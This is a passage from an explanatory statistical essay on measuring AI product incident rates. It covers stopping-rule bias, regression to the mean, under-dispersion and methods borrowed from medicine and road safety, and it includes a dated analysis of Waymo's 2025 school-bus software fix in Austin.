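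The no-response rate is even harder to estimate, because nobody can observe it directly after the developer's first fix. Medical statisticians estimate such quantities by asking what would have happened under a hypothetical intervention. In *Nonparametric efficient causal estimation of the intervention-specific expected number of recurrent events*, Rytgaard and van der Laan (2024) estimate how many events patients would have had if all of them had received a given treatment and none had left the study. The method allows patients to leave for reasons linked to their earlier events, but some patients with each possible history must remain under observation.

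When a developer patches its only product after every incident, no unpatched copy with the same history exists for comparison, so estimating the incident rate without them depends on an assumption about what the patches did. The evidence is better when some users keep running an old version, as can happen with downloadable models, though these users may differ from those who update.

### Records that end with an incident

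When a developer withdraws a product after an incident, the product's record ends with that incident, as a retired version's does in the example. Suppose a company withdraws a product at its k-th incident, after a total exposure of T. The obvious estimate of the hazard, k/T, is too high on average.

The total exposure T is the sum of k separate waits, each with an average of 1/h. Sums of this kind follow a *gamma distribution*, for which the average of 1/T is h/(k − 1). The average of k/T is therefore

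h × k/(k − 1).

*Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives this factor for measuring the rate of events such as nerve impulses from the gaps between them. The estimate is on average double the true hazard if the company stops at the second incident, 25% too high at the fifth and 5% too high at the twentieth.

If the company stops at the first incident, the average estimated rate is infinite. About 10% of first waits are less than a tenth of the average wait, and each gives an estimate more than ten times too high. About 1% are less than a hundredth of the average and give estimates more than a hundred times too high, and the pattern continues for ever shorter waits. In practice, the wait can't be shorter than some minimum, such as one conversation, so the average estimate is finite. By a formula from Shin and colleagues,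 stopping at the first incident gives an estimate 6.9 times too high on average if one conversation in 1,000 causes an incident, and 13.8 times too high if one in a million does.

The self-driving bus trial in Toyooka stopped at its first collision. One collision divided by a morning's driving gives an alarming rate, but a safe bus that happened to collide that morning would have had the same rate.

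When k is 2 or more, using (k − 1)/T instead of k/T removes the bias. It also makes the estimate less variable, because it shrinks every estimate by the same proportion. When k is 1, (k − 1)/T is always zero, and no formula that uses only the waiting time gives an unbiased estimate of h. Researchers can instead report T/k, the average exposure per incident, which is an unbiased estimate of 1/h even when k is 1. They can also combine trials. If a hundred similar trials each end at the first collision, 100 divided by their total distance is only about 1% too high on average.

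Other stopping rules cause the same kind of error. If a regulator suspends a service as soon as its running incident rate passes a fixed limit, the rate at that moment overstates the hazard on average. Shin and colleagues trace this result to Starr and Woodroofe in 1968.

The stopping rule may also come from the decision about when to analyze the data. Barlow, Sherlock and Tawn (2019), in *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules*, studied flood estimates for the River Lune in northern England. In December 2015 the river reached the highest peak flow ever measured in the United Kingdom. A flow that high would come less than once in 1,000 years based on the data up to 2014, but about once in 200 years with 2015 included. Agencies usually order a new analysis after a flood, so the data tend to end with an extreme value. For a simple model, Barlow and colleagues proved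 that keeping the last flood overstates the risk on average, and leaving out its year understates it.

Journalists and policymakers also tend to ask for an AI product's incident rate just after a serious incident. The right correction leaves out that incident but keeps the time that led up to it, which gives (k − 1)/T. Cutting the record back to the previous incident doesn't help, because the shortened record also ends with an incident. An analysis prompted by an unusually bad month is also subject to regression to the mean, in which a count selected for being high tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

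### Why the likelihood ignores the stopping rule

Statisticians often estimate a hazard by choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. The probability of the data, written as a function of the unknown hazard, is called the *likelihood*. This method does not take into account why the record ended.

Company A decides in advance to run a product for ten months and has 5 incidents. Company B decides to withdraw its product at the fifth incident, which happens at exactly ten months. If h is the monthly incident rate, the probability of A's 5 incidents in ten months and the probability density of B's fifth incident at ten months are both proportional to h⁵e^(−10h). This expression is largest when h is 0.5 incidents a month.

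Barlow and colleagues give the general reason. A stopping rule that depends only on the recorded data multiplies the likelihood by one, whatever the hazard, because the data determine whether the rule requires the company to stop.

Bias, however, depends on what other data could have occurred. If A repeated its ten months many times, the count would vary and the estimates would average h. If B repeated its policy many times, the time would vary and the estimates would average 1.25h. Some statisticians hold that only the observed data matter, so A and B have the same evidence. Others judge a method by how it performs over many repetitions, and by that standard B's estimate is too high on average.

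Which view matters depends on the user. Going by the likelihood alone, someone with a single record learns the same about the hazard from either company. But averaging the rates of many withdrawn products gives a figure that is too high, however many products are included.

Both views assume that the decision to stop depended only on what is in the record. But a developer may withdraw a product because its private logs show near misses that are not in the record. The withdrawal is then itself evidence of a high hazard, and a likelihood that ignores it will underestimate that hazard.

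More elaborate corrections carry risks. Berckmoes, Ivanova and Molenberghs (2018), in *Conditional bias reduction can be dangerous*, analysed a trial that stops early if its first results add up to zero or more and otherwise doubles in size. The ordinary average is slightly biased, but its error shrinks to zero as the trial grows. A popular correction for the stopping rule has an infinite average error at every trial size, because it occasionally gives absurd values.

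### Counts that vary less than chance predicts

The coding agent's count varies much less than a Poisson count, whose variance equals its average. Over all possible first years, it averages 8.5 with a variance of 2.2. Its standard deviation is therefore 1.5, compared with 2.9 for a Poisson count with the same average. Statisticians call such counts *under-dispersed*.

The fixes steady the incident count because each one lowers the hazard. Typically, three incidents occur in the first two months and bring the hazard down to 1.02. If five occur by chance, the hazard falls to 0.66 and the following months tend to have fewer incidents. If only one occurs, the hazard is still 1.6 and more incidents soon follow.

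*Birth-death processes* (2013) describes models that cover this case, where the rate of new events depends on how many have already happened. Event counts are under-dispersed if the rate falls as events accumulate and over-dispersed if it rises. If each of the agent's fixes raised its hazard by a quarter, the average waits would be 0.5 months, 0.4, 0.32 and so on, adding up to only 2.5 months for infinitely many incidents. Pénichoux and colleagues note that simulated data can explode in this way, and that researchers commonly hold the risk constant after a few events.

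Standard intervals assume Poisson variation, so under-dispersion makes them too wide. For eight incidents in a year, the usual 95% interval is 8 ± 1.96√8, or 0.20 to 1.13 incidents a month. The count varies so little from year to year that an interval of about 0.42 to 0.91 would be enough for the average realised rate. The wide interval happens to include the current-version rate of 0.34. After three years, however, a typical agent has had 13 incidents, which gives an interval of 0.16 to 0.56, and the current hazard of 0.11 falls below it.

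Intervals that are too wide also hide warning signs. A first year with 13 incidents would be about 1.5 standard deviations above average under the Poisson model, which few analysts would find remarkable. Given the agent's true variation, it is 3 standard deviations above average, which is strong evidence that the fixes are working less well than before. *The Gamma-count distribution in the analysis of experimental underdispersed data* (2013) reports the same loss of sensitivity in a greenhouse experiment on cotton plants, where the Poisson model missed effects of leaf loss and growth stage that two more flexible models detected.

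Trend tests can also miss the effect of fixes. The Laplace test, a standard trend test, compares the average date of the incidents with the middle of the period. If the hazard were constant, eight incidents in a year would have an expected average date of 6 months, with a standard deviation of 1.2 months. The incidents in the table have an average date of 4.2 months, which is 1.5 standard deviations early. The usual threshold is 1.96, so the test does not detect the 83% fall in the hazard. This is partly because successful fixes leave few incidents to test.

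Under-dispersion can be hard to see in records that pool chatbots with different incident rates. Suppose half the chatbots in a study average 4 incidents a year and half average 13, each with a variance of 2. Pooled, they have an average of 8.5 and a variance of 2 + 4.5² ≈ 22, so the counts look heavily over-dispersed even though each chatbot's variance is below its average. *Modeling Latent Underdispersion with Discrete Order Statistics* (2025) demonstrates this effect and shows that a Poisson model fitted to such data gives predictions that are too spread out.

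Incomplete reporting also hides the developer's response. If the developer fixes the agent after every incident but only a random half of the incidents are publicly reported, the ratio of the variance of the counts to their average rises from 0.26 to 0.63. With a reporting probability of 5%, the ratio is 0.96, almost exactly the 1 that a Poisson process would give, so an outsider could not tell from the variation in the counts that the developer was responding.

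## Before-and-after comparisons of a single fix

Companies and journalists usually judge a fix by comparing the number of incidents before and after it. This comparison doesn't require exposure data if people used the product equally in both periods. But developers tend to act after a run of incidents, so the period before a fix is usually worse than normal, and the fix gets credit for an improvement that would have happened anyway.

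### Why a useless fix looks effective

A hypothetical chatbot has incidents at a constant average rate of one a month, and its monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution. The developer ships a fix after any month with three or more incidents, but the fixes have no effect.

There are no incidents in 36.8% of months, one in another 36.8%, and two in 18.4%. The remaining 8.03% have three or more, which triggers a fix. Months with one or two incidents contribute 0.368 × 1 + 0.184 × 2 = 0.736 to the overall average of 1 incident a month, so the months that trigger a fix contribute the other 0.264. Those months therefore average 0.264 ÷ 0.0803 = 3.29 incidents each.

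The next month still averages 1 incident because the hazard never changed, so the useless fix appears to cut incidents by 70% (1 − 1 ÷ 3.29). This is *regression to the mean*. The trigger months had high counts by chance, which doesn't affect the next month's count.

After about 93% of these useless fixes, the next month has fewer incidents than the month that prompted the fix. A fix that halved the hazard would appear to cut incidents by 85%. An update that doubled the hazard would still appear to cut them by 39%, because the next month would average 2 incidents, compared with 3.29 in the month that prompted the update.

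The size of the illusion depends on how many incidents prompt the developer to respond. If a period has λ incidents on average and the developer responds when there are k or more, the periods that prompt a response average λ × P(k − 1 or more) ÷ P(k or more) incidents, where P is the Poisson probability of that count. The table applies this formula to the same chatbot.

| The developer responds to | Share of periods that trigger a fix | Average count in a trigger period | Average count in the next period | Apparent cut from a useless fix |
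|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more in a month | 26% | 2.39 | 1 | 58% |
| 3 or more in a month | 8% | 3.29 | 1 | 70% |
| 4 or more in a month | 2% | 4.23 | 1 | 76% |
| 6 or more in a quarter | 8% | 6.60 | 3 | 55% |
| 17 or more in a year | 10% | 18.43 | 12 | 35% |

The illusory drop in incidents grows with the threshold, because reaching a higher monthly count takes more bad luck. It shrinks as the counting period gets longer, because chance then makes up a smaller share of the count. But a developer who reviews incidents once a year and reacts only to the worst tenth of years would still seem to cut them by about a third with a useless fix.

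An analyst can also compare the months after a fix with the whole period from launch to the fix. Suppose monthly incidents follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, the fix has no effect, and the trigger month is the first with three or more incidents. The trigger month then averages 3.29 incidents. Every earlier month had at most two, so those months average 0.736 ÷ 0.920 = 0.8. If the trigger month was the sixth, the average before the fix is (3.29 + 5 × 0.8) ÷ 6 = 1.22, and the fix appears to cut incidents by 18%. If it was the twelfth, the average is 1.01, and the fix appears to have almost no effect. If it was the twenty-fourth, the average is 0.90, and the fix appears to raise incidents by 11%.

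Watching the chatbot for longer after the fix doesn't make the comparison less misleading. The chatbot averages 1 incident a month over both the next month and the next year, so a longer wait only makes the comparison look more reliable.

Highway records from Ontario show how large the effect can be. In one year, 62 one-kilometre sections of road had seven accidents each. The next year they averaged 5.0, a fall of 29%, although accidents across the whole network rose slightly. Some of these sections may have had repairs, but accidents fell by between 17% and 41% in every group of sections with at least one accident in the first year, and rose on the sections that had none.

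A cluster of incidents can also have a real cause, as the complaints about GPT-4o's sycophancy did. A monthly count would look much the same if the cluster were due to chance, so outsiders needed the date of the faulty update, which came before the complaints, to tell the difference.

### Event-dependent treatment

Medical statisticians use the term *event-dependent treatment* for an intervention whose timing depends on earlier outcome events. They have studied it closely in the *self-controlled case series*, a method for finding side effects of vaccines and drugs. The method uses only patients who had the event, such as a seizure, and compares how often it happened just after vaccination or drug exposure with how often it happened in the rest of the same patient's time. Each patient serves as their own control, so traits that stay the same, such as genes, cancel out.

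*Core Concepts* (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions for a valid estimate. Events must be rare or recur independently of each other. They must not affect how long researchers observe the patient, and must not change the chance of later exposure. A developer breaks the last condition by shipping a fix in response to an incident.

Incidents make fixes more likely, so before-and-after comparisons make fixes look more protective than they are. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* (Trang, Bazelier and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from drug research. Road accidents lead people to take anti-inflammatory painkillers, so accidents pile up just before the drug use and the drug looks as if it prevents them. The bias reverses when people with flu symptoms postpone a COVID-19 vaccination. Flu cases become scarce just before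 vaccination, so the vaccine looks as if it causes flu.

Newer versions of the method still have this problem. *The Symmetric Pair Matching Design* (Denz, Saatkamp and colleagues, 2026) pairs patients so that seasons and trends cancel out, but it still requires exposure to be independent of earlier events.

The usual remedy is to leave out a short period before the exposure. For example, a British study of COVID-19 vaccines and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, left out the 28 days before vaccination. *Delayed Exposures and Pre-Exposure Periods in Self-Controlled Case Series Studies* (Whitaker, Weldeselassie and Farrington, 2026) shows that this remedy can itself cause bias.

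They imagine patients observed for 100 days, with a 10-day risk window after a vaccine that has no effect on the event. Out of every 100 patients, 10 have the event in the risk window and 90 have it in the other 90 days, so the ratio of the two rates is 1. Now suppose that clinics postpone vaccination for anyone who had the event in the 10 days before the appointment.

If the clinics postpone vaccination by 10 days and everyone still gets vaccinated within the 100 days, the counts remain 10 and 90, and the ratio is still 1. Leaving out the 10 days before vaccination, which contain no events, leaves 90 events in 80 days. The ratio falls to 0.889, so a neutral vaccine looks protective.

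If the clinics cancel the appointments instead, the 10 patients never get vaccinated and drop out of the comparison. That leaves 80 events in 90 days and a ratio of 1.125. Excluding the 10 days before vaccination gives 80 events in 80 days and the correct ratio of 1. If some appointments are postponed and others cancelled, the best length for the excluded period is 10 days multiplied by the share of delays that end in cancellation, which researchers rarely know. Whitaker and colleagues therefore recommend the exclusion mainly as a check on the results.

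In real examples, excluding time before vaccination made little difference when events delayed vaccination only briefly. British children had convulsions 3.25 times as often as usual in the second week after a measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, and 3.11 times as often when the analysis excluded the 7 days before vaccination. Excluding this time mattered more in an Italian study of 174 people with Guillain-Barré syndrome, only one of whom got a flu vaccine after falling ill. The estimated risk in the second week after vaccination was 7.97 times the usual rate, but 5.50 times after the researchers excluded all the time before vaccination. A model designed for event-dependent exposure gave 5.82.

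Dropping the trigger month as unrepresentative can also overcorrect when incidents speed up the fix. In the chatbot example, this leaves only earlier months that had too few incidents to trigger a fix. They average 0.8 incidents, so the useless fix appears to raise incidents by 25%. Keeping every month since launch, including the trigger month, and pooling many products gives the right answer. For a single product, the rate since launch is still too high, at 1.35 a month on average, as with other records that end because of an incident.

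To copy the self-controlled design, an analyst of AI incidents would need a measure with a temporary effect, so that there is normal time before and after it. Most fixes are meant to last, but RubyGems' four-day suspension of new accounts is closer to what the design requires, as is a daily chat limit that a company later lifts. The analyst would also need the measure's exact start and end dates and a dated entry for every incident, including the repeats that the AI Incident Database files as variants.

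Trang and colleagues suggest another check that needs less data. It uses a *negative control*, an exposure that follows the same events but can't affect the outcome. For AI, a natural candidate is a public statement that a company issues after an incident without changing its product. If incidents fall as much after statements as after fixes, regression to the mean probably explains both falls. The check works best if statements and fixes follow clusters of incidents of similar size and bring similar publicity, since publicity can change reporting.

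### The Singapore palliative-care study

A self-controlled comparison cannot separate the effect of a permanent change from the effects of other changes at the same time. The *prior event rate ratio* adds a comparison group. Researchers match each treated patient with an untreated one and assign both the same start date, called the index date. They divide the treated group's event rate by the control group's before the index date, and again after it. If the treated patients were always sicker, both ratios are too high by the same factor, and dividing the second ratio by the first cancels it.

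*Strategy to control biases in prior event rate ratio method* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether palliative care reduces emergency department visits among people with advanced cancer. The data covered 2,706 patients with stage 4 cancer at the National Cancer Centre Singapore between December 2017 and August 2022. After excluding 135 patients who had already received palliative care, the researchers matched patients by age, sex and type of cancer to form 829 pairs. They compared up to 150 days before the start of care with up to 150 days after it.

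| Emergency visits per person-year | Palliative care | Controls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start of care | 3.59 | 0.78 | 4.60 |
| After the start of care | 3.39 | 1.07 | 3.17 |

Patients who received palliative care had 4.6 times as many emergency visits as the comparison group before it began and 3.17 times as many afterward, so the second row alone makes palliative care seem to triple visits. Dividing the two gives 3.17 ÷ 4.60 = 0.69, and the team's statistical model gave the same hazard ratio, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 0.86. Most readers would take this as good evidence that palliative care cuts emergency visits by about 31%.

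The treated patients' rate fell by only 6%. Most of the apparent benefit came from the controls, whose rate rose by 37%, as one might expect with a disease that gets worse. The treated patients had no such rise, but their starting rate would have been unusually high if an emergency visit led many of them to palliative care.

Ma and colleagues tested this by looking separately at each of the last six weeks before care started. The treated patients' visits were elevated in the last five weeks, when the ratio between the two groups was 4.76 times as high as it had been earlier. The researchers took this as an estimate of how much an emergency visit raised the rate of starting palliative care over the next five weeks.

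They then gave the controls the same tendency. If a visit makes patients start care 4.76 times as fast, a control's index date should also come sooner after a visit. For example, an index date 50 days after a visit would move to 50 ÷ 4.76 = 10.5 days after it. The method moves a date by at most 132 days. Many controls' "before" periods then end soon after an emergency, as the treated patients' do. After this correction, the hazard ratio was 1.00, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.26, so the apparent benefit had disappeared.

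The team also tested the method on simulated patients, where the true effect was known. When a treatment did nothing and each event quadrupled the treatment rate for 30 days, the uncorrected method gave an average hazard ratio of 0.84, and its 95% interval contained the true value of 1 only about half the time. With the correction, the average was 0.99 and the interval contained the true value in 94% of simulations. When the treatment halved the event rate, the uncorrected estimate was 0.42 and the corrected one 0.49. Across a range of other conditions with a true value of 0.5, the corrected average stayed between 0.455 and 0.539.

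The simulations support the correction, but the simulated data came from the same kind of model that the correction assumes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the correction doesn't remove all the bias, that they have no mathematical proof it works, and that analysts have little guidance on choosing the weekly windows. In the simulations, it identified the correct duration at least 92% of the time when events changed the treatment rate fourfold, but only 55% to 82% when they changed it twofold. The correction also assumes that one emergency visit doesn't make the next more likely, which is why Ma and colleagues call their palliative-care result inconclusive.

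Researchers can test whether having an event changes the chance of treatment before relying on the prior event rate ratio. Cheung, Ma and Mackenzie (2024), in *Two assumptions of the prior event rate ratio approach for controlling confounding*, applied a self-controlled case series to 12,901 vaccinated infants in The Gambia. They found no sign that pneumonia changed the chance of getting a pneumococcal vaccine, so the ratio may be safe to use there without a correction.

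To apply this method to AI products instead of patients, an analyst would match each product that got a fix with a similar one that didn't and compare their incidents before and after the date of the fix. To copy the correction, the analyst would give each unfixed product a date soon after one of its own clusters of incidents. If its incidents then fall as much as the fixed product's, the fix probably did little.

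This comparison requires many dated fixes, as well as products that had a cluster of incidents but got no fix. Xiao and colleagues found 112 incidents after which someone changed a system's design, far fewer than 829, and they involved many kinds of system. Companies also patch products quietly, so a product with no announced fix may have had one. Both groups would then improve, and a useful fix could appear to have no effect.

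Before-and-after comparisons are also harder when products are withdrawn during the study. Cheung and Ma (2025), in *Performance of prior event rate ratio method*, simulated patients who died or dropped out before a study ended. The common version of the ratio counts these patients in the "before" period but not in the "after" period. When 20% dropped out and the true ratio was 2, this version gave 1.83. Using only patients who stayed to the end gave 2.05, and this was accurate as long as earlier events didn't affect who dropped out. Companies often withdraw AI products because of earlier incidents, so neither version would be completely reliable.

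### When incidents change later incidents

The same research group then took up the assumption it had left aside, that one event does not affect the rate of later ones. *Bias reduction method for prior event rate ratio* (Ma, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) used a separate Singapore study of 600 patients with advanced cancer. Among the 575 patients analysed, an emergency visit in one 90-day period raised the odds of a visit in the next by 35%.

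The team's correction, the *conditional frailty* method, compares patients only with others who have had the same number of events so far. Patients who reach a third visit tend to be frailer than those who don't, so the method also estimates a hidden level of frailty for each patient from the data.

The ordinary prior event rate ratio was 1.45 across 185 matched pairs, using 70 days on each side of the start of care. The correction lowered it to 1.22, with an interval of 0.61 to 2.43. Neither figure is strong evidence of an effect in either direction. A conventional analysis that adjusted for the patients' recorded characteristics gave 3.61, so the choice of method changed the estimate far more than the correction did.

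In simulations where each event made the next less likely, the uncorrected ratio understated the treatment's effect by up to 26%, so a treatment that halved the event rate could appear to cut it by only 37%. When each event made the next more likely, the uncorrected estimate was up to 96% too high. The correction reduced the typical error to about 5%, but it introduced an error of about 10% when events had no effect on each other. Ma and colleagues therefore advise testing for dependence before applying the correction.

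Both problems can affect a single AI product, and they can work in opposite directions. If a major fix follows a cluster of incidents, the comparison exaggerates the fix's effect. If the developer has also been making a small repair after each incident, the comparison may understate it. The 2025 study did not combine its method with the 2024 correction or account for patients who died, so it does not provide a way to handle all these problems together. Conditional frailty sorts products by how many incidents they have already had, so an analyst would need each AI product's full incident history, which a database that merges repeat incidents can't supply.

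The group's estimates for palliative care are still changing. *Controlling unmeasured confounding and bias in evaluation of treatment effectiveness*, which Ma, Gandhi and colleagues presented at a conference in September 2026, reported a hazard ratio of 0.51 (interval 0.42 to 0.63), which would mean that palliative care halves emergency visits. This time they measured time backwards from each patient's death, because emergency visits become more frequent as death approaches, as *Reverse Time-to-Death as Time-Scale in Time-to-Event Analysis for Studies of Advanced Illness* found. Patients often start palliative care late, so an analysis that ignores this rise can wrongly attribute it to the care. The conference abstract doesn't mention a correction for event-dependent treatment, and it is unclear how much of the estimated reduction would remain after one.

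### Empirical Bayes

Road engineers have had the same difficulty for decades, because they usually repair junctions and bends that have just had many crashes. Srinivasan, Gross and Bahar (2016), in *Reliability of Safety Management Methods*, explain that a site picked for its recent crashes will often have fewer afterwards even without a repair. According to the US Federal Highway Administration, most American states still evaluate projects with a simple before-and-after comparison.

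Road safety engineers use *empirical Bayes* estimation, which combines a site's own crash record with the records of similar sites to estimate how many crashes the site would have had without the repair. According to the lecture notes *Crash Frequency Models Part 2* (2021), British researchers introduced the method to road safety in 1981, and Ezra Hauer refined it over the next decade or so.

Suppose fifty chatbots with similar use have an average of 4 incidents in a year, with a variance of 8. One of them has 12 incidents. Its developer ships a fix, and the chatbot has 6 incidents the next year. Someone who simply compared the two years would conclude that the fix cut incidents by 50%.

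If all fifty chatbots had the same hazard, chance alone would give the counts a variance of about 4, equal to their average. The actual variance is 8, so about half of the variation comes from chance and half from real differences between the products. The best guess is therefore that half of the chatbot's 8 excess incidents were bad luck. Without the fix, it would have had about 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8 incidents the next year, if nothing else changed.

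The comparison group helps account for changes other than the fix. If the other 49 chatbots had no fixes and their incidents rose by 10%, perhaps because people used them more, the expected count for the fixed chatbot becomes 8 × 1.1 = 8.8. It had 6 incidents, and 6 ÷ 8.8 = 0.68, so the estimated reduction is 32%. This estimate is very uncertain because the 6 incidents are subject to chance, and so is the estimate of 8, which has a variance of 4 under this model. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.27 to 1.74, which includes 1, or no effect.

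This calculation assumes that hazards across the chatbots follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. A simpler version assumes nothing about their distribution. To predict next year's average for units that had k events, it multiplies the number of units with k + 1 events by k + 1, then divides by the number of units with k. In Ontario, 33 road sections had eight accidents and 62 had seven, so the predicted average for the sections with seven was 8 × 33 ÷ 62 = 4.3. They actually averaged 5.0, which is much closer to this prediction than to the 7 that a simple before-and-after comparison assumes.

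To apply empirical Bayes to AI incidents, an analyst would need incident counts and exposure for dozens of similar units, and an unchanged comparison group. Few kinds of AI product include dozens of comparable products. A developer could instead use smaller units within its own product, such as types of failure or business customers running the same model, and compare those that got a fix with those that didn't. The developer's logs might contain enough detail for this, but public databases don't.

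Rival products make a poor comparison group because their developers also respond to incidents. Those responses make the rivals' incident counts vary less than a Poisson process predicts, so the formula attributes too much of a bad year to luck and understates the fix's effect. Robotaxi companies such as Waymo know their exposure, but one that updates its whole fleet at once has no cars running the old software for comparison.

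## Waymo's school-bus software fix, 2025 to 2026

Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo updated the software in its robotaxis because some of them had driven past stopped school buses. Its cars still passed stopped buses after the update, and a year later American regulators opened a query into whether the fix had worked. Outsiders can partly check this, because school buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that record violations whether or not Waymo reports them.

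Texas drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the bus moves on or the signals are switched off. All 519 of the Austin district's buses have cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The footage goes automatically to a contractor, whose staff pick out likely violations. The district's police then decide which are real and mail a ticket to the car's registered owner, as an assistant chief explained in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

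This process doesn't rely on Waymo or on a journalist, so the reporting probability is likely high and roughly constant. It could still have risen a little if staff looked harder at Waymo's cars once the story was in the news. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district's bus drivers had not reported any of the violations, and that officials went through the footage only after a much-publicised incident in Atlanta. That review covered the whole school year to date, so the count includes the early weeks.

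### The dated record

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, opened an inquiry on 17 October in response to a news report of the incident (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August, which it had deployed widely by mid-September. Waymo designs its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The software could then classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on. The November update gave priority to staying stopped.

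| Date | Event | Austin violations so far |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | School year begins | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its inquiry | not published |
| 29 October | School district asks Waymo to act | 12 |
| 5 November | Waymo starts the update and writes to the district about it | 14 |
| 14 November | Last violation before the remedy date | 19 |
| 17 November | Remedy date: Waymo finishes the update | 19 |
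| 1 December | Violation | 20 |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles | 20 |
| 11 December | Violation | 21 |
| 12 December | Violation | 22 |
| 19 December | Violation | 23 |
| 12 January 2026 | Violation | 24 |
| 14 January | Violation | 25 |
| 23 January | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) announces an investigation | 25 |
| 25 March | Violation | 26 |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles | 26, if Waymo is right that it has had no citations since March |

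The dates come from several sources, but they match the totals the district gave at the time. It reported 24 violations in mid-January, and on 9 March The Texas Tribune (2026) reported 25 tickets. The 26th is the incident of 25 March, which Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* says the NTSB added to its investigation. The sources disagree on one date. FOX 7 Austin lists a violation on 13 December, but that was a Saturday, and Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* gives 12 December.

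The recall Waymo filed on 10 December was a legal record of a finished repair, because the company owned every affected car and had already updated them all. Particle.news wrongly dates the fix to 11 December, which would put the 1 December violation before the repair rather than two weeks after it.

### The rate per school day

There were 65 weekdays from 19 August to the remedy date, or 64 without Labor Day. There were 80 from 18 November to 9 March, but also 64 if schools closed for Thanksgiving week, two weeks at Christmas and Martin Luther King Day.

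Before the remedy date, there were 19 violations in 64 school days, or 0.30 per school day. Afterwards, there were 6 in 64 school days, or 0.09 per school day. The rate fell by 68%.

The two periods are equally long, so if nothing had changed, each of the 25 violations would have been equally likely to occur in either one. The chance of six or fewer occurring in the second period would then be less than 1%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.10 to 0.82, so the true rate could have fallen by anywhere from 18% to 90%.

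A few extra days off would change the ratio little. Five more days of closure before the remedy date would make it 0.29, and five more after that date would make it 0.34. The choice of weeks to compare has a larger effect.

| Comparison | Before | After | Ratio of rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 March | 19 in 64 days | 6 in 64 days | 0.32 (0.10 to 0.82) |
| Leaving out the rollout, 6 to 17 November | 14 in 56 days | 6 in 64 days | 0.38 (0.12 to 1.04) |
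| Up to 6 November 2026, on Waymo's word | 19 in 64 days | 7 in about 174 days | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.34) |

The second row leaves out the seven school days from 6 to 14 November, when five violations happened, a rate of 0.71 a day compared with 0.25 a day until then. The fix was already on its way, so these five didn't prompt it, but because of regression to the mean, a cluster just before the remedy date still makes the fix look more effective than it is. Without those days, the interval just includes 1.

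The same five violations led to an early claim that the fix had failed. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter of 20 November, the district told Waymo that five violations had occurred after Waymo's 5 November letter assuring it that updates were in place. News outlets then reported five incidents "after" the update. But FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates all 19 violations on or before 14 November, three days before Waymo finished the rollout. The district had good reason to complain, since Waymo had written on the first day of a rollout that took nearly two weeks. The first dated violation after the remedy date was on 1 December, and the district's police chief described it in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving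 cars illegally moving past school*.

For those two weeks, Waymo had both old and new software on the road, allowing a comparison that is normally impossible when a whole fleet is updated at once. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December, asks which software version the car was running in each incident. The answers would show whether any of the five cars already had the fix.

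### What the fix was supposed to repair

In its recall report, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin had recorded 19 violations by then, so Waymo did not link at least 7 of them to the fault, and those may have had another cause. (The number is higher if any of the 12 citations were in Atlanta.) Over 64 days, that is at least 7 ÷ 64 = 0.11 violations a day, about the same as Austin's rate of 0.09 a day after the update.

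One explanation is that the update removed the new fault and returned the cars to roughly their earlier performance, much as OpenAI's rollback did with GPT-4o. The fix would then have worked as described, while the cars kept passing buses for other reasons. This explanation is only plausible, because it relies on comparing just seven violations with six and on Waymo's own sorting of the citations.

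This helps explain why the district and Waymo both sounded so confident. Waymo said it had seen "material improvement" since the update. The district counted every illegal pass, regardless of cause. It could see that its buses were still being passed, and it kept asking Waymo to stay off the roads when children were travelling.

### How much the cars were driving

The rates above are per school day, so they don't account for how often Waymo cars met stopped school buses. Waymo refused to suspend service during the morning and afternoon bus hours, so a pause did not cause the fall. If its driving in Austin grew by half after the update, the rate per mile fell by 79% (1 − 0.32 ÷ 1.5). If the hazard per encounter had stayed the same, encounters would have had to fall by 68%, which seems unlikely because Waymo was expanding.

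Published fleet figures are national and don't agree. In October 2025 NHTSA estimated that Waymo had 2,000 vehicles driving about two million miles a week. Two months later Waymo's recall covered 3,067 vehicles, probably because the company was counting its own cars and NHTSA was estimating. The query of November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles, but according to an October headline linked from Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet to 20,000, which implies it already had about 4,000.

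The best measure of exposure would be the number of stopped school buses each car encounters, which NHTSA requested. Waymo has said publicly only that its cars handle "thousands" of these encounters a week nationwide, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026).

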